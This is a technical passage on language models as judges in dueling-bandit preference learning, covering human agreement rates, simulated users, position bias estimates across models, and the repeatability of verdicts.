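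When chance agreement is one half, κ is twice the agreement rate minus one. If a judge reverses every verdict with the same probability e, κ equals 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which the errors shrink the gap between each win probability and one half. The number of duels needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, so a κ of 0.60 would require about 2.8 times as many duels as an error-free judge, and a κ of 0.25 would require 16 times as many. This conversion holds only when the error is symmetric in this way.

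Agreement rates also depend heavily on how ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, distinguishes exact agreement, where "tie" counts as a third verdict, from directional agreement, which excludes every pair that either judge called a tie. Two of its model judges had 66 per cent exact agreement and 82 per cent directional agreement. A dueling bandit needs a winner in every round, including on the pairs that the directional rate excludes, so that rate overstates the agreement to expect in a loop.

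### People disagree too

In the three-prompt example, 60 per cent of users prefer A to B, so two random users agree about this pair with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The best a judge can do is pick A every time, which matches a random user 60 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore agree with users more often than they agree with each other.

The best-known figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of pairs without ties. The experts agreed with each other on 81 per cent of such pairs, and on 63 per cent when ties were included. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model can approximate human preferences at scale. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as ties,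 so the 85 per cent excludes pairs on which GPT-4's choice changed with the order.

A judge can also match the rate at which people agree with each other and still fall short of the best possible judge. An agreement rate of 81 per cent between people is consistent with different maximums for a judge. If every pair splits people 89 to 11, a judge can agree with them at most 89 per cent of the time, so one that reaches 85 per cent is still four points short. If people are unanimous on 62 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum is 81 per cent.

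Many studies compare the judge with a majority vote instead, which further raises the highest agreement a judge can reach. If users prefer prompt A to prompt C in 80 per cent of duels, a judge that always picks A matches a single user 80 per cent of the time and the majority of three users 90 per cent of the time, while two single users agree only 68 per cent of the time. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about this comparison after finding higher agreement between its model judges and the human majority than between pairs of annotators.

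A fairer test is whether the model does as well as one more person, and *Puda* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Eight people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated personalised recommendations on three criteria, and the model's ratings had correlations of 0.53, 0.45 and 0.49 with the human averages. The reliability of a single rater in the same study implies that a ninth person's ratings would have correlations of about 0.64, 0.51 and 0.61. The model did somewhat worse, although *Puda* concludes that it captured the differences between conditions well enough to compare them.

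Disagreement can mean that raters are careless or that the two options are equally good. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't separate these cases. A 60:40 split may come from 100 people with firm opinions, or from 35 who prefer one option, 15 who prefer the other and 50 who see no difference and pick at random. Their method therefore lets raters declare a tie and estimates each rater's typical mistakes. On a set of rated summaries, it distinguished three experts from five crowdworkers by their labels alone. The human benchmark for a model judge therefore also depends on which raters the researchers recruit.

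### Agreement by type of task in 2025 and 2026

In more recent studies, agreement between models and humans varies widely with the task. *GuessArena* (2025) checked a judge's labels in a guessing game that tests knowledge of a field. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared replies by AI caregivers in conversations about dementia care. In *PRBench* (2025), models and experts marked whether answers to professional questions met each criterion on a list. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had models choose the better of two replies to hateful messages.

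| Source | Human reference | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GuessArena* | labels for 1,200 items | 92% (GPT-4o) | not given |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | majority vote on 400 pairs | 81% | 0.64 |
| *PRBench* | two experts, 101 tasks | not given | 0.60 (o4-mini) |
| *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* | human choices between replies | not given | 0.25 at best |

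The rows differ in their judges, references and tasks, so they don't form a ranking. Still, agreement seems higher on questions with checkable answers. In *PRBench*, the two experts had a κ of 0.59 with each other, so o4-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The best counterspeech result, 0.25, was for coherence. For suitability, which depends more on taste, no model got above 0.04 when both replies answered the same message. The counterspeech results come from older open models, and newer ones may do better.

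A model can misjudge answers even when they can be checked. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including some questions it could solve when asked separately. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced this to 3 of 20.

Sometimes a judge's errors all go in one direction. In the drug-discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human majority about an answer's completeness in seven cases, and it was stricter each time. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only once in 64 times.

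Adding more models may not help if they share their mistakes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight general-purpose judges was less accurate than one small model trained on human choices. In *GuessArena*, a vote of the other models also matched people's choices less often than GPT-4o alone did. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a contrary result, in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge. The mix of families may have helped, since it makes shared errors less likely.

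### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Suppose there are five arms, V, W, X, Y and Z, and people prefer them in that order. Judge 1 agrees with people on eight of the ten pairs but ranks X below both Y and Z. Judge 2 also agrees on eight but prefers both W and X to V. The table shows how many rivals each arm beats.

| Arm | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 4 |
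| X | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A learner finds the right winner, V, when it uses Judge 1, but settles on W when it uses Judge 2. W looks like a clear Condorcet winner because it beats all four rivals under Judge 2. If people prefer V to W with probability 0.6, their loss is the same as with prompt B in the earlier example.

The two judges score the same on the usual statistics. Both have 80 per cent agreement and, with shuffled answers, a κ of 0.60. Kendall's τ, which compares whole rankings by taking the share of pairs in the right order minus the share reversed, is also 0.60 for both. A mistake at the bottom of the ranking lowers τ as much as one at the top, though researchers often report τ as evidence that a judge preserves the order of the systems under test.

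Only the four duels that involve V decide whether it wins. If a judge's two errors fell at random among the ten pairs, V would keep all four wins in 15 of the 45 arrangements. With 20 arms, the best arm takes part in 19 of 190 pairs. A judge whose only error was on the top two arms would agree with people on 99.5 per cent of pairs but could still choose the wrong winner. If it instead reversed every duel without the best arm, it would agree on only 10 per cent of pairs and still choose the right winner.

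The example assumes that human preferences have a Condorcet winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) suggests this is often realistic when the arms are language models. All the preference matrices in its tests had a Condorcet winner, but they shared no other regularity, and circular preferences among the models below the winner were common.

### Judging for one person

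A population's preference matrix can hide how consistent individuals are. If 60 per cent of users prefer A to B, six in ten may always choose A while the other four always choose B. A judge that always picks A then matches the population's choices as often as any single answer can, but it is wrong for the same 40 per cent of users every time. A more accurate judge needs information about the individual user, and its accuracy is then limited by how consistently that user answers the same question when asked again.

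*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model predicts individual people's answers. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and economic games, then repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received varying information about each person and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. The questions had several answer options and were not duels.

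| Basis of the prediction | Match with the person's answers | Progress from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Age, gender and similar facts barely helped the model match people's choices, even though many simulated users are built from little else. The interview clearly helped, and so did the survey answers, from which Park and colleagues had removed the questions they were testing.

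Studies often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure, the best simulation scores 92 per cent, but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 per cent in an earlier version of the interview study was also calculated this way, and that it covers questionnaires and tasks but not behaviour in live interaction.

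The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games, in which participants divided or risked real money. The average error was 0.29 with both sources and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for participants' own second attempts. The simulations were also more rational than the people. These results are a warning for preference elicitation, which usually tries to predict people's choices rather than their opinions.

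*Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave models even more material, with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. On 17 tasks, including a pricing study, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 per cent accuracy. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the models reached 71.7 per cent, or 88 per cent of the human figure, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects in the tests.

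*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of 19 studies of the same simulated people, defines accuracy as one minus the error as a share of the answer scale, so near misses earn partial credit. If half the people answer 3 and half answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, predicting 3.5 for everyone is 87.5 per cent accurate but doesn't show who differs from whom. The paper therefore also measures the correlation between simulated and real answers across individuals, which is the first measure to check for a personalised judge.

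Personalised judges are often compared with outside annotators instead of the user, which is an easier test. In the study with 90 per cent agreement, the judge read a user's profile and chose the better of two answers for that user, and its choices were compared with those of nine computer science students who had read the same profile. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with two outside annotators who followed the same guidelines, and found a weighted κ of 0.87. Both results mean that the model reads a description much as other people do. If the description leaves out what the user cares about, the model and the annotators can agree and still be wrong about what the user would choose.

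*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) has a better design. The model builds a profile from 80 per cent of a user's ratings and then judges items from the remaining 20 per cent, so its judgments can be compared with that user's own ratings of the same items.

### Proxies for bidders

A model can also answer on someone's behalf in an auction. In a combinatorial auction, participants bid on packages of items, because a buyer may want two items only if she can have both. Ten items form 1,023 possible packages, too many for a bidder to value one by one. Auction designers have long used software proxies that ask the bidder selected questions and use her answers to respond to the auctioneer.

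Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, let the bidder describe her wishes in ordinary language. A language model interprets the description, and a classical learning procedure turns it into valuations. Their best design needed a fifth as many queries as classical methods to come close to an efficient allocation, which gives the items to those who value them most. They tested it in an environment they built themselves.

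*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses a language model as a proxy to elicit preferences in problems such as allocating places on university courses. It reports better allocations and less effort for participants, but calls for careful testing before adoption, like the testing an earlier course-allocation system went through.

These proxies replace most of the questions a person would otherwise answer, but their information still comes from that person. A model that answers from a demographic profile has no information from the person to correct its errors.

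### Learning more from each human answer

The alternative is to have the person make every comparison and to learn more from each answer. Verma and colleagues do this by choosing the most informative comparisons. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) uses each answer to learn about more than one pair. If a customer prefers tuna sushi to cucumber sushi, her answer may also be evidence about her preference between salmon and egg.

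In their method, a verdict on one pair becomes a partial observation of related pairs, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for the strength of the relation. Suppose a pair has 20 direct verdicts and 20 related ones. Relative to the direct verdicts alone, the margin of error changes by the factor

√2 / (1 + w)

At w = 0.9 the margin shrinks by about a quarter, as if the customer had answered 16 more questions about the pair itself. At w = 0.2 it grows by 18 per cent, so the learner would have done better ignoring the related verdicts. The break-even point is about w = 0.41.

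The gain can be large when there are many arms. The regret bound for ordinary methods grows with K². If the arms fall into groups, Wang and colleagues replace K with the number of groups or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater, and divide the bound by the smallest weight. For 100 arms in ten groups of ten, K² falls from 10,000 to 100. Dividing by a smallest weight of 0.5 doubles the bound, which still leaves a considerable improvement.

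The weights come from the similarity of the options, and then from the user or a language model, which estimates how closely two comparisons are related. The model helps interpret the person's answers but never supplies a preference. Its errors can still do damage, because the guarantee assumes correct weights. Wang and colleagues expect direct verdicts, as they accumulate, to outweigh mistaken ones, but a customer who answers only 20 questions may stop before that happens.

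The method was tested on rankings of ten kinds of sushi from 5,000 customer orders and of ten cars from 60 people, among other problems. Over 2,000 rounds, it had lower regret than standard algorithms, including Double Thompson Sampling. The rankings came from people, but the rounds simulated a group's combined preferences. No one answered questions during the rounds, so the results don't show how an individual would respond to the method.

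People can also explain their choices. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026), the arms are language models, and a user compares their answers to find a suitable one. The learner, CUPID, keeps a probability for each objective the user might have, such as low cost or speed, and updates it after every duel. The user can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". A separate language model then marks the candidates that fit the remark, and these get a bonus in the next selection. A cap on the bonus keeps one remark from overriding the duels.

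In tests with simulated users, CUPID found a suitable model after an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds, depending on the type of user, compared with 1.6 to 4.2 rounds without remarks. A sentence of explanation therefore saved up to two rounds, which is useful when each round requires someone to read two long answers.

### The case for simulated users, and the main objection

There is a strong practical case for replacing human judges with models. Separating two arms with a gap of 0.01 takes about 18,400 duels. At ten seconds per verdict, a person would need 51 hours, and most answers take longer than ten seconds to compare. A model can judge the pairs in parallel. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses bandit methods to decide which answers are worth comparing, cites the cost and delay of human annotation as its reason for using a model judge.

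Simulation also lets researchers run experiments that would be difficult with people. They can test several algorithms on the same simulated user, and because they know the user's true objectives, they can compute regret exactly. Nguyen and colleagues also tested CUPID with misleading and meaningless remarks.

One objection to simulated users is that they tend to confirm the assumptions built into them. In CUPID's automated tests, the simulated user is a language model given a list of 34 objectives, data on how well 25 models meet them, and the few objectives this user cares about. CUPID works from the same kind of data. Its success in these tests shows that it can recover preferences based on the listed objectives, but real users may choose an answer for its tone or some other reason missing from the list.

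Nguyen and colleagues also tested CUPID with real people. In blind trials with 51 participants, its choices cost less than those of a method based on a public leaderboard, and participants rated their quality as similar or better. CUPID's advantage grew when participants had only vague objectives, which is where the list should have been least adequate. The trials are good evidence for the learner but weaker evidence about the simulated users, because people rated the final choice and the simulation's individual verdicts could still have been wrong.

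Known distortions in simulated answers can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Park and colleagues found that answers to different questions are more strongly correlated in simulated people than in real people, and that interviews and surveys closed about 60 per cent of the gap. A learner that generalises from one answer to related questions would probably look more efficient with simulated users than it is with real ones. Simulated answers also vary too little between individuals, so a single arm for everyone may look better than it should.

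More accurate predictions reduce these problems, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* treats predicting human choices and replacing human judges as separate questions, which seems right for a dueling bandit. A developer can check the replacement directly by asking real users to compare the arm the simulation selected with its closest rivals. In the five-arm example, users would need to judge only W's four duels, and about 185 verdicts on the duel against V would expose Judge 2's mistake.

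## Preference for the first or second option

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the option in one slot, first or second, whatever that option is. A developer can check for it without human verdicts by swapping the two options and asking again. If the judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, it has picked the first slot both times.

Researchers usually measure position bias with two numbers. The first is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner after the options are swapped. The second is the share of the remaining pairs on which it picks the first slot both times. The first number alone can mislead, because a judge can be inconsistent without any position bias. For example, a judge that picks A over B with probability 0.62 in either order, independently each time, names different winners in the two orders 47 per cent of the time. Its inconsistent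 verdicts favour each slot equally often, whereas those of a biased judge mostly favour one slot.

### A logistic model of the order effect

The usual model adds a position term β to the Bradley-Terry model. When arm i comes first and arm j second,

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j) + β))

A positive β favours the first slot, and a negative β favours the second. The term is on the same scale as the scores, so with β = 2.4, being in the first slot has the same effect as a score advantage of 2.4. An unbiased judge would choose an arm with that advantage 92 per cent of the time, but the biased judge chooses it only half the time when it comes second.

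The position bias β can't be estimated from verdicts in a single order. If A always comes before B, a score difference of 0.5 with β = 2.4 gives the same win rate as a difference of 2.9 with no bias. Judging each pair in both orders separates the two. A's log-odds are the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. They equal the score difference plus β when A comes first, and the score difference minus β when A comes second. With a score difference of 0.5 and β = 2.4, the log-odds are 2.9 and −1.9. Half their sum is the score difference, 0.5, and half their difference is β, 2.4. Zhang and colleagues prove this for BayesJudge, including when the judge may declare a tie, since the tie option cancels out of the odds of A against B. Swapping does not detect a preference for long answers, because an answer has the same length in both positions.

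Plain counts of swapped pairs are enough for a rough estimate. If the judge's verdicts are independent, then for any pair

P(first slot wins both times) / P(second slot wins both times) = e^(2β)

The difference in quality cancels, so half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts estimates β. In pairs where the same arm wins in both orders, β cancels instead. A wins both times e^(2(s(A) − s(B))) times as often as B does, so these pairs contain the evidence about quality.

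### What random order does to the margin

A common remedy is to randomize the order in every duel. A's chance of winning is then the average of its chances in the two slots. If β is constant, this average is above one half exactly when A has the higher score, so the Condorcet winner and the Copeland counts stay the same. However, the gap between A's chance of winning and one half gets smaller. The table shows this for a score difference of 0.5, with the number of duels again chosen so that the 95 per cent margin of error equals the gap.

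| β | A wins when first | A wins when second | A wins in random order | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 190 |
| 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 430 |
| 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1,200 |

With a first-slot preference of β = 2.4, A's chance of winning falls from 0.62 to 0.54, and the learner needs about ten times as many duels. An equally strong preference for the second slot would have the same effect. For this pair, the bias lowers A's chance of winning as much as reversing 34 per cent of verdicts at random would. Unlike random reversals, position bias shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. An arm with a score lead of 4 still wins 92 per cent of its duels, compared with 98 per cent without the bias.

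Most of the noise in this procedure comes from choosing the order at random. The learner can remove that noise by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts, recording half a win for each arm when they contradict each other. A's expected share of wins is still 0.54, but the variance of the average of two verdicts falls from 0.124 when each order is chosen at random to 0.041 when each order is used once. The learner therefore needs roughly 400 queries instead of 1,200 to separate A from B, which is still more than three times as many as it would need with an unbiased judge.

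If β is known, the learner can also choose the more informative order. When A comes first, it wins 95 per cent of the time, so the verdict gives little information about quality. When A comes second, the result is less certain. If the learner always puts A second and corrects for β, it needs only about twice as many queries as with an unbiased judge. For this reason, the learner in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chooses the order along with the pair. This reduction in queries depends on a good estimate of β, because showing the pair in only one order no longer cancels the bias.

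Zhang and colleagues suggest another remedy: combining two judges with opposite position biases. In their simulation, their method recovered the error patterns of human raters with a final error of 0.082 when it used such a pair, compared with 0.131 when it used a single unbiased judge. However, a single judge biased towards the second option did slightly better than the pair, at 0.078, so the benefit of opposite biases is uncertain.

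### When the bias depends on the pair

Random order guarantees that the better arm wins more often only if the first slot gives both arms of a pair the same advantage. Suppose A leads B by 0.5, but the first slot adds 1 to A's score and 2.4 to B's. A then wins 82 per cent of duels when it comes first and 13 per cent when it comes second. In random order it wins 47 per cent, so B looks better. Swapping the order of the pair can't reveal this error, because a judge with a constant first-slot advantage β of 1.7 and a slight preference for B would produce the same win rates.

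The slot advantage may also be the same for both options in a pair but differ between pairs. Random order then leaves the winner of every pair unchanged but shrinks the margins by different amounts. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 and leads both C and D by 1.5, and the slot advantage β is 3 in A's duels with C and D and zero in all others. A still beats every rival, with an average win rate of 0.60. B loses to A but beats C and D by more than A does, and its average win rate is 0.61. A learner that looks for the Condorcet winner will choose A, while one that ranks arms by average win rate will choose B.

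It is hard to tell how often real judges behave like this. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Shi and others showing that order sensitivity depends on how difficult the comparison is. But a constant β would also produce this pattern. With β = 2.4, the same option wins in both orders in 17 per cent of comparisons at a score difference of 0.5 and in 83 per cent at a difference of 4. To show that β itself varies, a study would have to estimate it separately for easy and hard pairs.

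### Loops that list the leader first

A loop can also lack randomisation because nobody thought to add it. If a program that runs Double Thompson Sampling pastes the two arms into the prompt in the order it picked them, the current leader always comes first. A program that runs Winner Stays could likewise always put its current champion first.

If the learner always puts the current leader in the first slot, position bias gives one arm an advantage in every duel. Suppose B has taken the lead through early luck, although A's score is higher by 0.5. With β = 2.4, B wins 87 per cent of its duels against A, and no challenger can expect to win a majority unless its score is more than 2.4 higher than B's. If the learner uses B for 10,000 rounds, the users' regret is about 1,200. With β = −2.4, even a leader with the highest score loses most of its duels, so the lead keeps changing and the learner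 has difficulty settling on one arm.

The record of such a loop may not contain the evidence needed to estimate β. Cai and colleagues prove that verdicts determine a judge's scores and its β only if the comparisons connect all the arms and contain at least one closed circuit in which the effects of order do not cancel. The shortest such circuit is one pair compared in both orders. A circuit of three arms also works. For example, if A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, adding up the log-odds of the first slot cancels the scores and leaves 3β. If a leader always comes first and meets each challenger in turn, the comparisons contain no circuit, however many duels there are.

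Duels between challengers would complete a cycle of comparisons, but the estimate would then depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the arm listed first wins all three duels in the example, the judge may favour the first slot or have circular preferences. Asking about the same pair in both orders avoids this ambiguity.

### How DIAL separates order from quality

DIAL combines verdicts from many judges. For each judge, it jointly fits a score for every arm and a constant β for the judge's preference for the first or second option, using all of that judge's verdicts and their recorded order. It then sets β to zero and takes the judge's preferences between arms from the scores. Later steps estimate what the judges have in common and adjust it using a limited number of human labels.

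Cai and colleagues fit β in this way instead of averaging the two orders because the averages generally do not follow a Bradley-Terry model, even if the judge does within each order. For example, if three arms have scores spaced 2 apart and β = 2.4, the top arm beats the middle one in 69 per cent of averaged verdicts, and the middle arm beats the bottom one equally often. A Bradley-Terry model would then predict that the top arm beats the bottom one 84 per cent of the time, but the true average is 92 per cent. As with symmetric error, the mismatch matters mainly when the learner has to estimate the strength of preferences.

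Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preference data, with every comparison judged in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept mostly one order, so that only 5 per cent of comparisons were swapped. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored their order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices. DIAL stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. This suggests that a small share of swapped comparisons can be enough to keep DIAL stable. The result is only indirect evidence about loops that list the leader first, because the researchers fixed the uneven mix of orders in advance and no learner was choosing the duels.

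### Measurements on fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues measured β for fifteen judges in July 2026. Each judge compared short answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements drawn from lists of true and false statements, so the researchers knew its quality. Each set had 30 answers, and the judge saw every pair in both orders, which made 870 comparisons per set. The prompt asked which answer was more accurate and complete, and allowed only A or B in reply.

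| Judge | β | Sets of answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +1.74 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.18 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.08 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | 10 |
| Phi-4 | +0.32 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −0.08 | 3 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | −0.31 | 1 |
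| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | −1.30 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 5 |

Nine of the fifteen models have a β of at least 0.8 in size, six towards the first slot and three towards the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, both capable models, are among the most biased towards the first slot, although the figure for Opus comes from a single set of answers. The worked example used β = 2.4 because that is the size of DeepSeek-chat's bias.

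The same experiment supports the claim that a constant β does not change the winner when both orders are present. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model with no position term to all the verdicts and counted how many of the five fully correct answers in each set ranked in the top five. All five did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as judges, and four did on average with DeepSeek-chat. The number was lower for some weaker judges, but position does not seem to be the reason. For the five judges that most favoured elaborate answers, 61 per cent of the correct answers ranked in the top five with or without a majority vote over the two orders.

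### The same judge on two tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured three of these judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. BayesJudge adds β to one option's score and subtracts it from the other's, so its estimates must be doubled to be comparable with those above. The table includes the doubled values and the swap counts.

| | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
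|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose verdict changed with the order | 329 | 142 | 908 |
| First slot chosen both times | 27 | 38 | 1 |
| Second slot chosen both times | 273 | 68 | 794 |
| β on news summaries | −1.14 | −0.22 | −4.70 |
| β on Moon answers | −0.84 | −0.08 | +0.05 |

The remaining changes, such as a winner in one order and a tie in the other, do not consistently favour either slot. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many pairs the counts cover, but their main experiments use 1,000. If the counts also cover 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 9 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 86 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

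Half the logarithm of the ratio of the counts gives −1.16 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, close to the BayesJudge estimates. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives −3.3 instead of −4.7. That figure depends on the one pair where the first summary won both times, so neither value is precise. BayesJudge also recovered only 70 per cent of a simulated judge's bias in a test. Still, the bias is clearly very strong, and its direction is not in doubt.

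GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved similarly on both tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Outright errors in the Moon answers may partly explain this, because they let the judge decide on quality and rarely rely on position. They can't fully explain it, because six statements allow only seven quality levels, so at least 50 of the 435 pairs in each set had equal quality. A strong bias towards the second slot should have appeared in those pairs.

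The prompts also differed. On the news summaries, the judge had to read a source article, was asked about overall quality instead of accuracy and completeness, and could declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time and can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant one. Xu and colleagues left the Claude models at their default setting. The temperature could have enlarged a preference for the second slot, but it is unlikely to have created one this large. Since everything changed at once, we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered. Cai and colleagues also count Claude Haiku 4.5 among their order-sensitive judges, which suggests that the Moon answers may be the exception.

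Position bias sometimes carries over between tasks. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied a related bias in six open models that scored single answers by choosing from a list of five described scores. An unbiased model would choose each position in the list 20 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position between 23 and 28 per cent of the time on all four datasets. Gemma-3-27B chose the last position between 25 and 31 per cent of the time. The smaller Gemma-3-12B was less consistent, leaning towards the last position on three datasets and the first on the fourth.

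A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a published β applies to a new task. If the loop randomises the order and the bias is constant, a wrong β won't change the winner, but it can make the planned number of duels far too small. With the β measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Moon answers, a learner would need about 120 duels to detect a score difference of 0.5. With the model's β on the news summaries, it would need about 86,000 duels in random order, or about 3,400 queries if it asked about each pair in both orders. A trial on 100 pairs in both orders, with the loop's own prompt, answer options and temperature, takes 200 calls and would reveal a bias as large as the one on the news summaries.

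## Repeated questions and circular preferences

A judge can be consistent by giving the same verdict each time it reads the same pair, or by giving verdicts on different pairs that fit a single ranking, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that neither kind of consistency guarantees the other. If a judge ranked the arms by a random shuffle before every run, its verdicts within a run would fit one ranking, but that ranking would change between runs. A judge that always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would repeat its verdicts perfectly, but no ranking would fit them.

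In one study, three language models compared homeless households in need of housing and emergency patients in need of treatment. Llama's judgments came closest to fitting a single ranking, while Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. A developer who measured only one of these kinds of consistency would have picked Llama or Qwen depending on the kind measured.

### How often repeated verdicts differ

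At temperature zero a model should return the same verdict every time, but models served from the cloud sometimes don't. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same stored answers. Likely causes include rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, though Ayyagari did not test these causes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair at temperature one and ten times at temperature zero.

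| Judge | Source | Changed verdicts, temperature 0 | Changed verdicts, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ayyagari | 0.13% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ayyagari | 3.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ayyagari | 4.9% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ayyagari | 5.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yagubyan | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yagubyan | 7.9% | 13.9% |

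Ayyagari measures changes in verdict by how often two runs disagree, while Yagubyan measures them by how often a verdict differs from the judge's own majority. A judge that gives the minority verdict 10 per cent of the time would therefore score 18 per cent on Ayyagari's measure and 10 per cent on Yagubyan's. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality and randomised their order on every trial, so position bias may explain some of the changes. Xu and colleagues, who measured β for fifteen judges, found that GPT-4o-mini flipped only 8 per cent of its verdicts at temperature one.

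*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges change 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when asked again at temperature zero or with a random string added to the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70 per cent at temperature one.

Most changes of verdict occur on a few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on about 12 per cent of the comparisons in Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time, as would happen if the model gave the same verdict in about seven or eight runs out of ten. In Yagubyan's experiment, each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight of the 29 pairs, and gave its less common verdict more than 20 per cent of the time on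 eight others.

A flip rate also depends on the set-up. In a pilot with 80 of the same requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9 per cent, over twenty times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot compared two Gemini models directly and let the judge answer in free text, while the main experiment compared each model with an old version of GPT-4 and required a fixed answer format. The cloud service may also have returned some stored replies instead of running the model again, so Ayyagari treats the rates as lower bounds.

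### Fresh inputs instead of repeats

Claude Haiku 4.5, the most repeatable judge in the table, is also the judge that chose whichever news summary came second, in both orders, for 794 pairs. Repeating the question in the same order would not have exposed this preference. Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have had a flip rate of zero.

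Voting over repeated verdicts has the same limit, because it finds the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 11 verdicts matches the majority of 50 with 95 per cent probability on average, compared with 87 per cent for a single verdict. On the 15 least stable pairs, even 50 verdicts were not enough to reach 95 per cent.

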